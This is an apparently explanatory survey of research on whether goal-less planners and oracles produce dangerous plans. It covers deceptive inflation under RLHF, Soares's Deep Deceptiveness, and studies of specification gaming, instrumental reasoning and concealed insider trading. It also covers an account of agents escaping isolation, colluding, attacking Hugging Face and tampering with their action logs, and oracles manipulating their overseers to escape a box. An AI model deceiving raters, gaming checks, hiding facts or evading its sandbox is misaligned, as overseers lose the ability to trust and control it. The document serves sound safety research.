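The trusting rater's feedback teaches the assistant to take the worst of the three actions. More comparisons of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because the rater can't tell the two kinds of silence apart. If the rater is more than 50% suspicious, normal installation becomes the best choice. Lang and colleagues ran their own version of this example, varying the rater's suspicion and the penalty for discarding errors, and the learned behavior switched exactly where their theory predicted.

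They call this failure *deceptive inflation*. The system's behavior looks better to the rater than the behavior that is actually best, and the rater overestimates its value by more on average. In the table, the rater doesn't overestimate normal attempts, because every result is visible. When errors are discarded, 40% of attempts end in a silent log, and the rater overestimates each of these by 18 points, which averages to 7.2 points across all attempts.

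Suspicion causes the opposite failure, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. In their second example, the assistant installs NumPy, another software package, which by default prints nothing when the installation succeeds. The assistant can also print a long, detailed log, which the rater dislikes reading. If the rater suspects that silence means the assistant skipped the task, the long log gets better ratings than a silent success. The assistant then learns to print the log so that its work looks good, and the user gets a slightly worse result. Lang and colleagues compare this to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly hour with an adviser proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

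In the NumPy example, a rater who takes silence as a sign of success can also be misled when the installation is skipped, because skipping it never produces an error message. If attempts sometimes fail visibly, skipping every installation can get better ratings than trying.

Lang and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the learned behavior must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with the best behavior. The first condition is that what happens completely determines what the rater sees. The second is that the learned behavior has the highest apparent value but isn't the best, and the best behavior has a lower apparent value.

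The reason takes only a little arithmetic. For any behavior,

*apparent value − real value = average overestimate − average underestimate.*

The learned behavior has a higher apparent value and a lower real value than the best behavior, so its apparent value minus its real value is larger. The rater must therefore overestimate the learned behavior by more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimate it by less, which is overjustification. The argument doesn't depend on the system's beliefs, goals or plans, so it applies equally to a system that has none.

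How to fix the problem is less clear. If raters knew exactly how the system behaves and reasoned perfectly, apparent and real value would coincide, but then they would hardly need the logs. Lang and colleagues tried a training method that accounts for what the rater can see and what the rater believes about the rest. In four small tests with a simulated rater, ordinary RLHF never found the best behavior, and the adjusted method found it in three. They attribute one of the three to luck. In the CUDA example, a successful installation looks the same to the rater whether or not the assistant discarded errors, so even perfect knowledge of the rater's beliefs can't show how much the rater would mind the difference. The method also needs a description of those beliefs, which nobody has for real people.

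Experiments on people suggest that the effect isn't limited to toy examples. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge whether the models' answers were correct. After the training, the answers convinced people more often but weren't correct more often. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long passages of text and by 18.3% on programming problems. Nobody had asked the models to mislead anyone. People with more time to check are harder to fool, but those who review a planner's output will often be in a hurry too.

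### Obstacles and general problem-solving

Soares argued in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023) that developers could not fix this problem by looking inside the system and penalizing any thoughts about misleading people. He was responding to researchers at large AI companies who had suggested that simply training AI not to be deceptive had a decent chance of working.

He begins by arguing that whether deceiving its operators would help an AI with its task depends on facts outside the AI, namely the task and the operators. If the operators reject some useful proposals or take a long time to review them, getting around the review would help with the task, whether or not the AI has noticed this.

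Suppose the developers train the AI until it no longer has any thoughts that they recognize as deceptive. It still has the general skills that make it useful. It investigates when something takes longer than it should, breaks problems into parts, and tries another way of describing a problem when the first gets nowhere. None of these skills is deceptive, and removing them would make the AI far less capable.

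Soares argues that such skills can combine to exploit the helpful fact about the operators without any step looking like deception. The trained aversion works on problems described in familiar terms, such as operators and what they believe, but the same problem in more abstract terms may not trigger it. Developers could try to extend the aversion to abstract problems, but this might damage the AI's ability to solve harmless problems of the same form, such as strategy games and network routing.

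He concluded that early success would be weak evidence. A simple AI may avoid deception reliably because it knows only the obvious ways to deceive, which the training covered. Its general skills can develop gradually on harmless tasks and first produce deception when they are already strong. In a footnote he gave the extreme case of an AI that decides a task is too hard for it and writes another AI to do it. Leaving its own restrictions out of the new system isn't a deceptive act in itself, so it wouldn't trigger a detector for deceptive thoughts. The paperclip script in Veedrac's story could do something similar without any plotting, if its commands called a model that nobody had trained against deception.

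Soares illustrated this with a detailed story about an AI working with a biology laboratory, but warned that the story was unlikely, implausible and too specific. He expected real AI thinking to be stranger and harder to read. He answered people who dismiss the story for this reason by arguing that any AI able to do such work must organize its thinking somehow, and that whatever tools it uses will also combine in unintended ways. This is plausible, but it doesn't establish how often a dangerous combination would arise, or whether it would arise before an easier one that developers could notice and correct.

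He described two ways to solve the problem. One is to change the world so that deceiving its operators wouldn't help an AI, and the AI would correctly conclude this however hard it thought about it. The other is to make sure that the AI never combines its thoughts in a way that exploits the usefulness of deception. He thought that most people who expected honesty training to work were relying on the second, and that it requires a much deeper understanding of the AI's mind than they assumed. Developers might have to limit which subjects the AI thinks about, and have many competent people review every new combination of ideas that suddenly makes success look more likely.

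One method that Sahbane and colleagues tested in small games trains a player as if its signals couldn't affect the other player's decision, which removes the reward for deceiving. In the game with the two fighters it worked, and weak fighters learned to retreat. In a second game, one player knows a number and the other has to bet on it. The first player usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can gain more from a wrong bet. There the first player learned nothing, because the only useful thing it could do was influence the bet. A planner that gives advice is also useful only through its influence on decisions.

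Their other method checks each new strategy for deception in every possible situation and rejects it if it ever deceives. This produced the best honest strategy in both games. It is closer to what Soares asks for, since it checks whether the strategy would deceive someone, not whether it contains a deceptive thought. But the method needs an honest strategy to start from, and checking every situation is practical only because the games are tiny. Nobody could do it for a plan to cure cancer, because nobody can list every situation that could arise.

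In a footnote to *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares reported several objections that Mark Xu, of the Alignment Research Center, had raised to a draft. Xu thought that people who want honest AI mostly want to train it to report its own thinking faithfully, not just to penalize deception, and that a story in which that training fails would be more persuasive. He also saw the paper's story as a case of an AI that doesn't understand the consequences of its own actions. Soares replied that he had met researchers who did propose just penalizing deception. He also thought that shallow training in faithful reporting would fail for a similar reason, because the AI would understand its own thinking but not care about reporting it.

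Xu still did not understand why the easiest way around the training would be an elaborate translation into an abstract problem instead of "something far more mundane". Soares called this a fine question and left it open. A mundane route would make deception more likely, but also more likely to happen early, while the AI is weak and developers can still learn from the mistake. Soares's more pessimistic conclusion depends on the easy routes being closed off while harder ones remain, which would happen if developers trained against each route they found.

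### How much survives without objectives

Soares wrote throughout about an AI's "local objectives", the aims of whatever part of the task it is working on, such as avoiding a delay. A planner with no lasting objective can still have these during a search. The fact that deception would help also doesn't depend on the planner, because, as Yudkowsky argues, the world determines which outputs lead to high-scoring outcomes.

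However, the planner's scoring function determines whose review counts as an obstacle. Suppose a planner compares two versions of a plan. The candid version works 60% of the time if followed, but it mentions a frightening step, so the user follows it only half the time. The vague version works 50% of the time if followed, and the user follows it 90% of the time. (These numbers are invented too.) A planner that scores plans by their chance of success *if followed* ranks the candid version higher, 60% to 50%. A planner that scores them by the chance that the outcome happens after it prints the plan ranks the vague version higher, 45% to 30%.

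The first planner has no goal that depends on its plan being carried out, so it has no reason to get past the user's review. It may still recommend deceiving a regulator, because a regulator could block the plan while the user is following it. The difference between the two planners can also disappear if a plan takes a year to carry out. The user may lose their nerve halfway, and a planner that counts this as a failure of the plan may favor plans that hide alarming facts from the user.

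The later part of Soares's story, in which the AI notices that certain thoughts keep failing and investigates why, doesn't apply to a planner that stops after each answer. This requires a system that remembers its failures and has some reason to repair itself. A planner without memory would have to find a way around the restriction again in every answer. But if it found one during training and the result got a good rating, training would make it more likely to take the same route next time, even without memory.

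*Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* (2023), a reply to Soares, illustrates this with simulated organisms that the computer scientist Charles Ofria studied around 2000. To limit how fast they reproduced, Ofria paused the simulation after each mutation, measured the mutant's reproduction rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it reproduced faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to stop reproducing in the test environment and resume outside it. When he made the test harder to recognize, they evolved to speed up at random, so they sometimes passed.

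The organisms had no thoughts, so a detector for deceptive thoughts would have found nothing. According to the reply, deception can be a property of the environment and its overseer more than of the thing that deceives. If developers select against deceptive thoughts but still reward the results of deceiving people, they may get an AI that deceives people without thinking about it. Selection over many attempts takes the place of the planning a human con artist would do in advance. This version of the argument doesn't require even local objectives, but it does require many attempts and a reward for the misleading ones.

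Ofria eventually had the simulation track reproduction rates along each line of descent and automatically delete any organism that reproduced faster than its ancestors, wherever it was. One respondent took this to mean that Ofria was watching for trouble and shutting it down, and found it a weak model for AI safety because people might notice danger too late. A commenter explained that the fix worked better than that because the rule now applied in the organisms' normal environment, so passing a test no longer gained them anything. The commenter doubted that selecting for features that merely accompany slow reproduction would have worked nearly as well.

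Developers can partly copy this with software by checking what the assistant installed, not just what the log records. Doing so is harder for a plan that someone will carry out only once, because the hidden consequences appear after the decision.

A more promising approach, according to the reply, is to find an AI's objectives inside it and train it until those objectives include not deceiving people. An AI that cared about this would use its own abilities to notice when someone was about to get the wrong idea. That solution fits an agent better than a planner without goals, which has no lasting objective to find or correct. The planner's developers would have to build honesty into its scoring function, for instance by scoring a plan partly on whether a reader could correctly predict the effects of following it. To apply such a score, they would need to know the plan's hidden consequences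 themselves.

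## What has been observed in AI systems

Suppose a model's plan for winning a contract includes lying to the customer. The lie might serve a lasting goal that the model acquired in training. It might simply help with the task, since a customer who believes it is more likely to sign. Or training may have rewarded similar lies, so the model now tells them out of habit whether or not they help. The claim about search requires only that the lie helps with the task, so an experiment supports the claim best when it rules out both a lasting goal and a trained habit.

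The most direct experiment would ask models only for plans, on tasks ranging from easy to nearly impossible. Researchers would count how many of the plans that work involve deceiving people, breaking rules or taking resources, and vary how many candidates each plan was chosen from. There is very little published work of this kind, but several studies of models that only write text include parts of this experiment.

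### Models that only write text

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested eight language models from eight companies as financial assistants at an invented manufacturer. Each model read a company document containing an ambiguous warning sign and a company expert's reassuring explanation, then wrote an assessment of how serious the problem was and whether to tell the board. In one document, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, and the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the level the company had to report.

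In a third of the 3,600 trials, the instructions contained no objective. In another third, they gave the model the primary objective of maximizing profitability and told it neither to raise false alarms nor to miss real problems. In the rest, they also listed the costs of both kinds of error. With the profit objective but no list of costs, the models dismissed the warning 6.8 percentage points more often than with no objective, and the share of assessments that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4% to 60.5%. The models also rated the same documents as less serious, though the instructions did not tell them to play down risks.

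A standing goal can't explain this difference, because the same models read the same documents in every condition. The study also tested nine objectives on four of the models, without the wording about false alarms. Asking for efficiency or growth raised dismissals by 9.7 points each, and asking for profit raised them by 8.3. A safety objective had almost no effect. The study concludes that the direction of the objective drives the effect. But if the models served whatever objective they had, a safety objective should have made them more cautious than no objective. An instruction to use reasonable diligence raised dismissals by 6.1 points, though that could be chance. Part of the effect may come from instructions that sound like ordinary business, whatever they ask for.

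The experiment also didn't measure whether dismissing the warnings would have earned more, so it can't show that the models had found a better plan for making money. The models acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning in more than 99% of cases. Without an objective, 56.0% of the reasoning contained financial arguments for telling the board, such as that an investigation costs less than a lawsuit. With the profit objective, this fell to 46.1%, while the share containing financial arguments for dismissing the risk rose from 24.2% to 36.1%. The models may have been imitating the way people talk when profit is the priority.

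Training also matters. Dismissals rose by more than 15 points for OpenAI's o4-mini and xAI's Grok 3 Mini, but hardly at all for models from Anthropic, Google and Alibaba. The study deliberately used borderline cases, and reports that every model flagged clear violations. Task difficulty stayed the same throughout, and each model wrote only one assessment per trial, so the study doesn't show how stronger searches would behave.

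Questions with stated payoffs show more directly how a model ranks options. In a sample answer from *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025), GPT-4o decides whether a company should respect its users' privacy. If the company and its rival both respect privacy, each earns 44 units. If only one violates it, that company earns 66 and the other earns 22. If both violate it, each earns 30. GPT-4o compared the cases and chose the violation, which earns more whatever the rival does. It could reach this answer without any objective beyond the payoffs in the question. In another sample answer, about a contract, the model reported truthfully despite the risk of bankruptcy, so it doesn't always choose by payoff.

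*Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) comes closest to counting how many plans are dangerous. An automatic checker sorts the plans that models write for easy and hard physical tasks into those that don't reach the goal, those that reach it dangerously and those that reach it safely. The main measure, *safety precision*, is the share of working plans that are safe. Subtracting it from one gives the share that are dangerous, which is the quantity that matters in Wentworth's argument about cancer plans. But the dangers in this study are physical, and a plan can contain one that doesn't help it reach the goal. That makes them more like the flaw in the fusion generator than like lying to a regulator.

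### Power-seeking answers during training

*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025) compares models trained by reinforcement learning with models trained on human preferences to see which more often pursue instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, consists of 76 written scenarios about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behavior, pretending to be aligned, and deception. A second model judges whether each answer expresses reasoning in pursuit of instrumental goals.

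Different models differ in many ways besides their training method. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, avoided this problem by following a single model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training, using saved versions that its developers had released. The model first learned to imitate example answers, then to favor the better of two answers, and finally got rewards for answers that a program could check, for example in mathematics and coding. The same scenarios gave very different results along the way:

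| Stage of training | Share of answers judged instrumental | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| After imitating examples | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The scenarios never changed, so the task alone can't explain these results, which also count against the idea that models talk more about gaining power the more their training rewards success. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that this kind of training may narrow a model's behavior to the reasoning that the checking program rewards.

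The evidence comes only from a small model and a small benchmark, on which one changed answer changes the rate by 1.3 points. A second judge model agreed with the first on only 69% of answers on average, and on 55% at step 200, where the rate peaked. The judges scored what the answers expressed, not whether the plans in them would work. Alparslan and colleagues warn that a positive score doesn't show that a model has a corresponding internal goal.

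### Exploiting the way a task is scored

*Specification gaming* means doing something that scores well on the measure of success but that developers or users didn't intend. The claim about search predicts this behavior, though here the flaw is in the test rather than the request. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings where models could do this. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a model has to summarize an article, but the file is empty, and the check tests only for a summary in the right format. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the check and invented a summary.

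Every leading model tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and two Claude models did so least. In one of the settings with the highest rates, the model only has to answer a multiple-choice question, and it learns that the grader will give the most points for a particular wrong answer. A model that chooses this answer needs no objective beyond the question, though it does have to aim for the grader's points.

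In another setting, which looks more like self-preservation, an email assistant decides which messages its user should read. One message recommends replacing the assistant with a better one. The researchers measured how much more often the models hid this email than a similar one about replacing a different assistant. They interpret hiding it as a sign that the model cares about its rating, but a model that wanted to avoid replacement would also hide it.

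Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues studied the effect of training by comparing four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first further, mostly with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The second model gamed specifications more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The rate rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings but only 43% in the others, which fits with this training often involving code. They couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular exploits or a general style of reasoning that finds them. The earlier models were also sometimes too weak to get far enough in a task to cheat.

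The smallest of these increases, 32%, was in a larger model from the same OLMo family. In a preliminary test of that model size, Alparslan and colleagues found that the share of instrumental answers fell from 35.5% to 22.4% over the same training. The two results are compatible if this training made the model better at finding high-scoring answers without making it more inclined to talk about hacking or avoiding shutdown. This would fit the claim about search better than the idea that reinforcement learning gives models a general desire for power. But the two studies used different tests, and one model family is not much evidence.

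Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also varied how much the same models could reason before answering, which is a rough way to vary the strength of a search. All six models gamed specifications more often with high effort than with low effort, but the difference clearly exceeded the uncertainty for only three. Every model also had at least one setting where more effort reduced the rate. The two Claude models gamed specifications at least as often with no reasoning as with any amount of it. Longer reasoning can help a model find an exploit, but it can also give the model time to notice that it shouldn't use one.

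Telling the models not to use a particular exploit brought the rate close to zero in the sales setting but reduced it much less in the coding settings. A model that stops recording false sales once someone forbids it probably doesn't have a standing goal that requires them, and may have interpreted the quota as permission to record them.

In a chess study by Bondarenko and colleagues (2025), reasoning models tampered with the environment that ran the game. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues consider this earlier study too narrow to show how common such behavior is. An ordinary chess engine considers only legal moves, but a language model that controls a computer can also consider changing the game. Both are asked to win, so the difference comes from what the system can do and whatever its training taught it about rules.

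### Agents under pressure to succeed

An experiment shows little about search if the harmful step is already in the agent's instructions. In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), 16 models were told to protect a company's profits in a scenario involving fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, seven of them systematically. Two Claude models and two OpenAI models resisted. This is worrying evidence about what models will go along with, but none of them had to discover the crime as a way to make money.

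An older experiment by Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn (2024), described in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), is more relevant. They had GPT-4 act as a trading agent under pressure from its manager to perform well. It made an illegal trade on inside information, then concealed its reasons when it reported to the manager. The concealment helped with the task, just as hiding deaths from a regulator helps a drug plan. The 2026 paper studied compliance with rules and found that agents under pressure to finish a task also get around them. Comparing their behavior with and without that pressure can help distinguish the effect of the task from that of a standing goal.

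Cheating has become common enough to distort measurements of what models can do. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same setup.

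The model's estimated time horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these numbers a reliable measurement. It believes the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, though METR says their review didn't change its conclusions.

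METR's definition also shows why it is misleading to say that such a model only pursued the task. If the instructions forbid a strategy and the model uses it anyway, it is pursuing a passing score instead of the task as written. That score may be what the model's training rewarded or what the model takes to be the real task. A planner that prints text can also pursue a passing score instead of the task, as the model that invented a summary did when it read the check.

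### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a particular program using a specified weakness. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and nearly all the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

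Many of the agents had impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. In Bayes' rule, this is the extreme case of a hard task, where no honest plan works and every plan that gets a passing score is a cheat. The agents that first went looking for ways to cheat usually had impossible tasks, which gives some support to the prediction that harm rises with difficulty. But an agent can also report that a task is impossible, so difficulty alone doesn't force it to do harm.

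The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers the benchmark wanted without doing the tasks. But they predicted that the scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any answer obtained this way. METR concluded that the attack seemed mainly intended to find out how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. The scorer didn't check the record, so much of the attack looked necessary to the agents only because their prediction was false.

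METR used AI to classify the reasoning that 100 agents wrote out as they joined the attack. Each agent could get several tags, which included interest in the scorer (97 agents), interest in solutions or other agents' records (89), interest in shared infrastructure or credentials (66), and helping other agents or the group (21). Only 25 had a direct assignment from another agent or had joined through a division of labor. At least 20% of the agents METR examined showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% tampered with it on a small scale. In the cases METR saw, the agents reasoned about deceiving the automated scorer, not people.

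All of this is what one would expect from a search for a passing score. The agents pursued credentials and infrastructure because these are useful for many tasks. Their behavior toward each other fits this explanation less well. Some agents ran experiments that risked or ended their own chance of passing to get information for the others. One with a large remaining budget gave up its run under pressure from other agents, though it already thought it was likely to fail. Agents often shared useful discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks. A search that scored plans only by whether its own task succeeded wouldn't choose these actions. An OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate in some situations, so this may be a trained habit that carried over to a situation where nobody wanted it.

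In their written reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it was unethical, but this rarely stopped them. One agent with the same instructions and opportunity recognized the activity as malicious and stayed out of it.

Two METR employees and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI and had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading of about 1,300 very long transcripts. They found that these copies made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The researchers couldn't run the main model. Their investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training, and OpenAI redacted some details of the main model's training. The investigation therefore gives good evidence of what the agents did, weaker evidence of why, and almost none about whether the reasons were learned goals. According to The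 Decoder, shortly before the investigation began, METR had called on AI companies to investigate the motives behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives.

### Telling the explanations apart

The agents at Hugging Face, like the model in METR's June tests, had been trained extensively. One interpretation is that training gave them goals, such as getting a high score or helping other agents, that they would pursue wherever they had the chance. This is close to Christiano's expectation that a system rewarded in many different situations will come to want reward. The other interpretation is that they did what each test seemed to ask for, and the harm came from a capable search with a bad measure of success. That would support the claim that a search without goals can produce dangerous plans, and mean that removing learned goals wouldn't have prevented the attack.

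Three changes to the experiments would help to distinguish these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts in its simplest form.

| Change | Standing goal | The step helps with the task | Trained habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the model a different task in the same situation | The harmful step remains | It remains only if it still helps | It remains if the situation resembles training |
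| Guarantee that the task will succeed | It remains | It disappears | It may remain |
| Train a copy without rewarding exploits | Depends on where the goal came from | It can reappear on hard tasks | It becomes rarer |

Researchers could rerun the Hugging Face agents' benchmark after convincing some agents that they had already passed. If those agents still tried to break into other companies' systems, wanting a passing score couldn't be the reason. Researchers could also give agents the same tasks without mentioning a score. Training a copy of a model would answer the question that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues had to leave open, but outsiders can't do this with the largest commercial models.

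These experiments work best on agents. To test the claim about plans directly, researchers could keep one model fixed and change only how strongly they select among its answers. Suppose it writes 1,000 plans for a task, and 1% of them involve deceiving someone. The researchers then take the plan with the best predicted chance of success, and repeat this many times with new sets of 1,000. If 15% of the winners are deceptive, selection has multiplied the rate by fifteen, although the model hasn't changed. If the rate stays at 1%, deception gives no advantage on that task. Repeating the comparison on harder tasks would show whether the advantage grows. (The percentages are invented.)

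The score would have to measure whether a plan works, not whether a judge likes it, because a judge who disapproves of lying would give deceptive plans lower scores. The benchmark for physical tasks already checks automatically for both success and danger. To use it for this purpose, researchers would need to add people whom a plan could deceive or rob, and a believable model of how those people respond.

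## What tool and oracle designs remove and what they leave

Proposals for AI that only gives advice differ in what they remove. A tool shows its plans and leaves the action to people. An oracle in a box can affect the world only through its answers. Some more restricted oracles get no reward for how people react to their answers, and others can only pick an answer from a short list. None of these restrictions changes which plans for curing cancer would work, so the danger depends on whether a harmful plan can still reach someone who will follow it.

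### Tool AI

Karnofsky thought it would be easy to keep calculating separate from executing. He gave the example of Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent but could just as well have listed its top candidate answers with their scores. He believed practically all existing software could run as a tool, and usually did.

He argued that this also removes the reason to deceive. A tool's instructions don't tell it to maximize anything, so he considered it a category error to say that it wants something. It might misinterpret a question and rank a bad option first, but it wouldn't do so to trick anyone. He also answered the objection that a tool would need to act in order to collect data. It could treat its existing data as fixed, and explain what else it would collect and why.

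Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) examines a short program that Karnofsky had written to show what he meant by a tool AI. The program predicts the outcome of every possible action, scores each outcome with a function built from the user's request, and reports the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky counted four abilities the program needs that nobody had said how to build: understanding what the user wants, predicting consequences, finding good plans without trying every action, and explaining the result.

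Even route planners take shortcuts in their search, which usually lead to a good route but not always the best one. Mathematicians took 15 years to prove that some Rubik's Cube positions need at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that solves any position in at most 20. To do this, they had to work out the structure of the puzzle and invent a new method. A planner that beats human plans in general would have to do this kind of research itself. Its answers would then depend on its shortcuts as well as its scoring function, because the shortcuts would make some plans easier to invent than others.

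Explaining the result is also hard. If someone asks the chess computer Deep Blue why they should move a pawn, the full answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. A DNA sequence from a planner would be hard to check too. Designers could score plans partly on whether people understand them, but then the system is selecting among explanations, and someone has to decide how to score those.

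A commenter gave an example of how this could go wrong. A user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that they will soon die and nothing can prevent it. The user then dies by suicide, so the disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the prediction was accurate. If the system scored explanations by their outcomes instead of their accuracy, it might give a false one that leads the user to do what it rates as good. If it scored them by the user's happiness, it would favor persuading the user to take drugs. Yudkowsky didn't claim that any particular failure was certain.

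All three versions score an explanation by its effect on the reader, which Karnofsky hadn't proposed. In the comments he described the design more exactly, using AIXI, computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent. The program would compute the best policy, print it with a fixed procedure that has no goal, and answer questions about the policy's effects. People would adjust the program until the policy looked safe, then carry out the policy by other means. This design resembles the planner that recommends the candid plan because it scores plans by their chance of success if someone follows them.

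Yudkowsky replied that AIXI could represent the world in any way, so its predictions might not be about anything a person would recognize. He also argued that a fixed procedure for reporting a plan's effects needs a criterion for which ones to mention. For example, a plan might free up computer storage by overwriting everyone's music. A list of every changed file would be too long to read, so the program must be built to treat the loss of music as important. A tool could therefore leave out a terrible side effect even if nothing had selected it to hide such effects.

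Karnofsky answered that software developers solve such problems all the time. Google Maps doesn't reason the way a person does, but its map lets people see what it predicts. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to be a useful guide. He pointed to the winning entry in a competition to predict which films Netflix customers would like, which blended 107 algorithms and made it hard to tell why it recommended anything. Karnofsky guessed that the winners had good ways of finding out. Yudkowsky didn't think the problem was impossible, since he expected that keeping parts of his own planned AI understandable might be 30% of the total difficulty. He also accepted that a planning oracle might turn out to be the right idea, but denied that it was an obvious one.

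Karnofsky's program is also ambiguous about what it predicts. A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a post that reprinted this part of his essay, asked whether the program predicts what happens if people carry out an action or what happens if the program prints it. A program that predicts the effects of printing may rank vague plans above candid ones, and a programmer could write it that way in a single line without noticing.

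Even when the tool is built as Karnofsky intended, people still have to judge its output. A commenter on his essay worried that people might follow complicated plans they didn't understand, but thought, as Shah later did, that a tool would need more intelligence than an agent to cause a disaster this way.

### Oracles in a box

Karnofsky complained that earlier writing treated an oracle as an agent trapped in a box. The main example was *Thinking inside the box* (2012), in which Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control an AI that acts only by answering questions. They thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. An oracle that wanted to get out could manipulate the people in charge, pretend to be benevolent, offer bribes, or give answers with subtle effects that eventually lead to its release. In informal role-playing experiments,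 people playing the AI persuaded their supervisors to release them surprisingly often.

An oracle with no lasting objective has no reason to try any of this. But the box restricts only the oracle. A plan that involves seizing laboratories passes through the same text channel as a recipe, and the people who read the plan are already outside the box.

Yudkowsky argued before 2012 that oracles need goals to decide how to think, because producing a very good answer requires choosing what to find out and picking from an enormous number of possible answers. Karnofsky found this argument vague. It also doesn't show that the system needs an objective that lasts beyond the answer. A chess engine that only analyzes positions has no such objective, but it still has to decide which moves to examine further. The argument does show that removing the lasting objective leaves the search in place.

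### Prediction and planning

Answering "What happens if we do X?" may take as much knowledge of the world as answering "Which X would bring about Y?", but only the second question requires a search over plans, because the first already specifies X. If somebody asks what would happen if they bribed a regulator, a good predictor describes the consequences, but the idea of the bribe came from the person asking.

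A short program can use a predictor to search for plans. It generates a million candidates for X, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to bring about Y, and keeps the best. This is Karnofsky's program with the predictor as one of its parts. If a single candidate scores highest, the program has performed a search of about 20 bits. The predictor could be honest and keep no memory of earlier questions, and each of the million answers could be harmless to read. If the candidates were like those in the invented hard case, half of the successful plans would still be harmful.

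Unlike a planner alone, a predictor lets the program or its user ask further questions about the winning plan, such as whether it depends on anyone believing something false. A predictor with no stake in the plan has no incentive to distort the answer. This helps only with harms that somebody thinks to ask about, which was the problem in the fusion generator example.

A person can also get a plan out of a predictor by asking it one question, such as "Given that deaths from cancer fall by 90% in the next ten years, what did people do?" The predictor has to weight possible futures by the same rule as the Outcome Pump. If the drop has a one in a thousand chance of happening, the question amounts to a 10-bit search.

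Here the ordinary probabilities are those of things people might actually do, so most answers would probably be unremarkable, such as someone finding a better drug or officials changing the way they count deaths. As the outcome becomes less likely, the answer depends more on whatever rare events could bring it about and is less limited by ordinary human behavior. A predictor trained on human writing may also have little basis for judging such events, so its answers might become nonsense before they became dangerous.

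### Predictions that come true because people read them

In Demski's story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a company is developing a machine to predict everything, including politics and the weather. An intern objects that the machine can't be a passive observer if everyone uses it. If it predicts that stocks will rise, they will rise. Several different predictions may each come true if the machine makes them, so something has to determine which one it makes.

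Suppose a newspaper prints a predictor's estimate of the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. If the estimate is 50% or lower, depositors stay calm, and the bank fails 2% of the time. If it is higher, they rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails 99% of the time. A printed estimate of either 2% or 99% would therefore be accurate.

Now suppose the system chooses the estimate that will get the best score. A failure counts as 1 and survival as 0, and the penalty is the square of the difference between the estimate and the result. For an accurate estimate *p*, the average penalty is *p* × (1 − *p*), which is 0.0196 for the 2% estimate and 0.0099 for the 99% estimate. A bank run makes the result easier to predict, so the system prints 99% and ruins the bank. It does this with no aim beyond a good score on this one question.

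Most predictors don't choose their answers this way. They adjust to past data, so a predictor trained only on data from a calm bank will predict 2%. But even this kind of learning can drift. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses an invented rule in which a company's profit, once a prediction is published, becomes 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted profit. If a company would have made 6 and the published prediction is 6, it makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

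If the predictor learns from that result and predicts 7.8 the next time, the company makes 8.88. The predictions climb through about 9.5 and 9.9 towards 10.5, where they match the actual profit, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. Each step only corrects the previous error. Nothing in the process compares 10.5 with 6 or favors higher profit, yet the profit ends up 75% higher.

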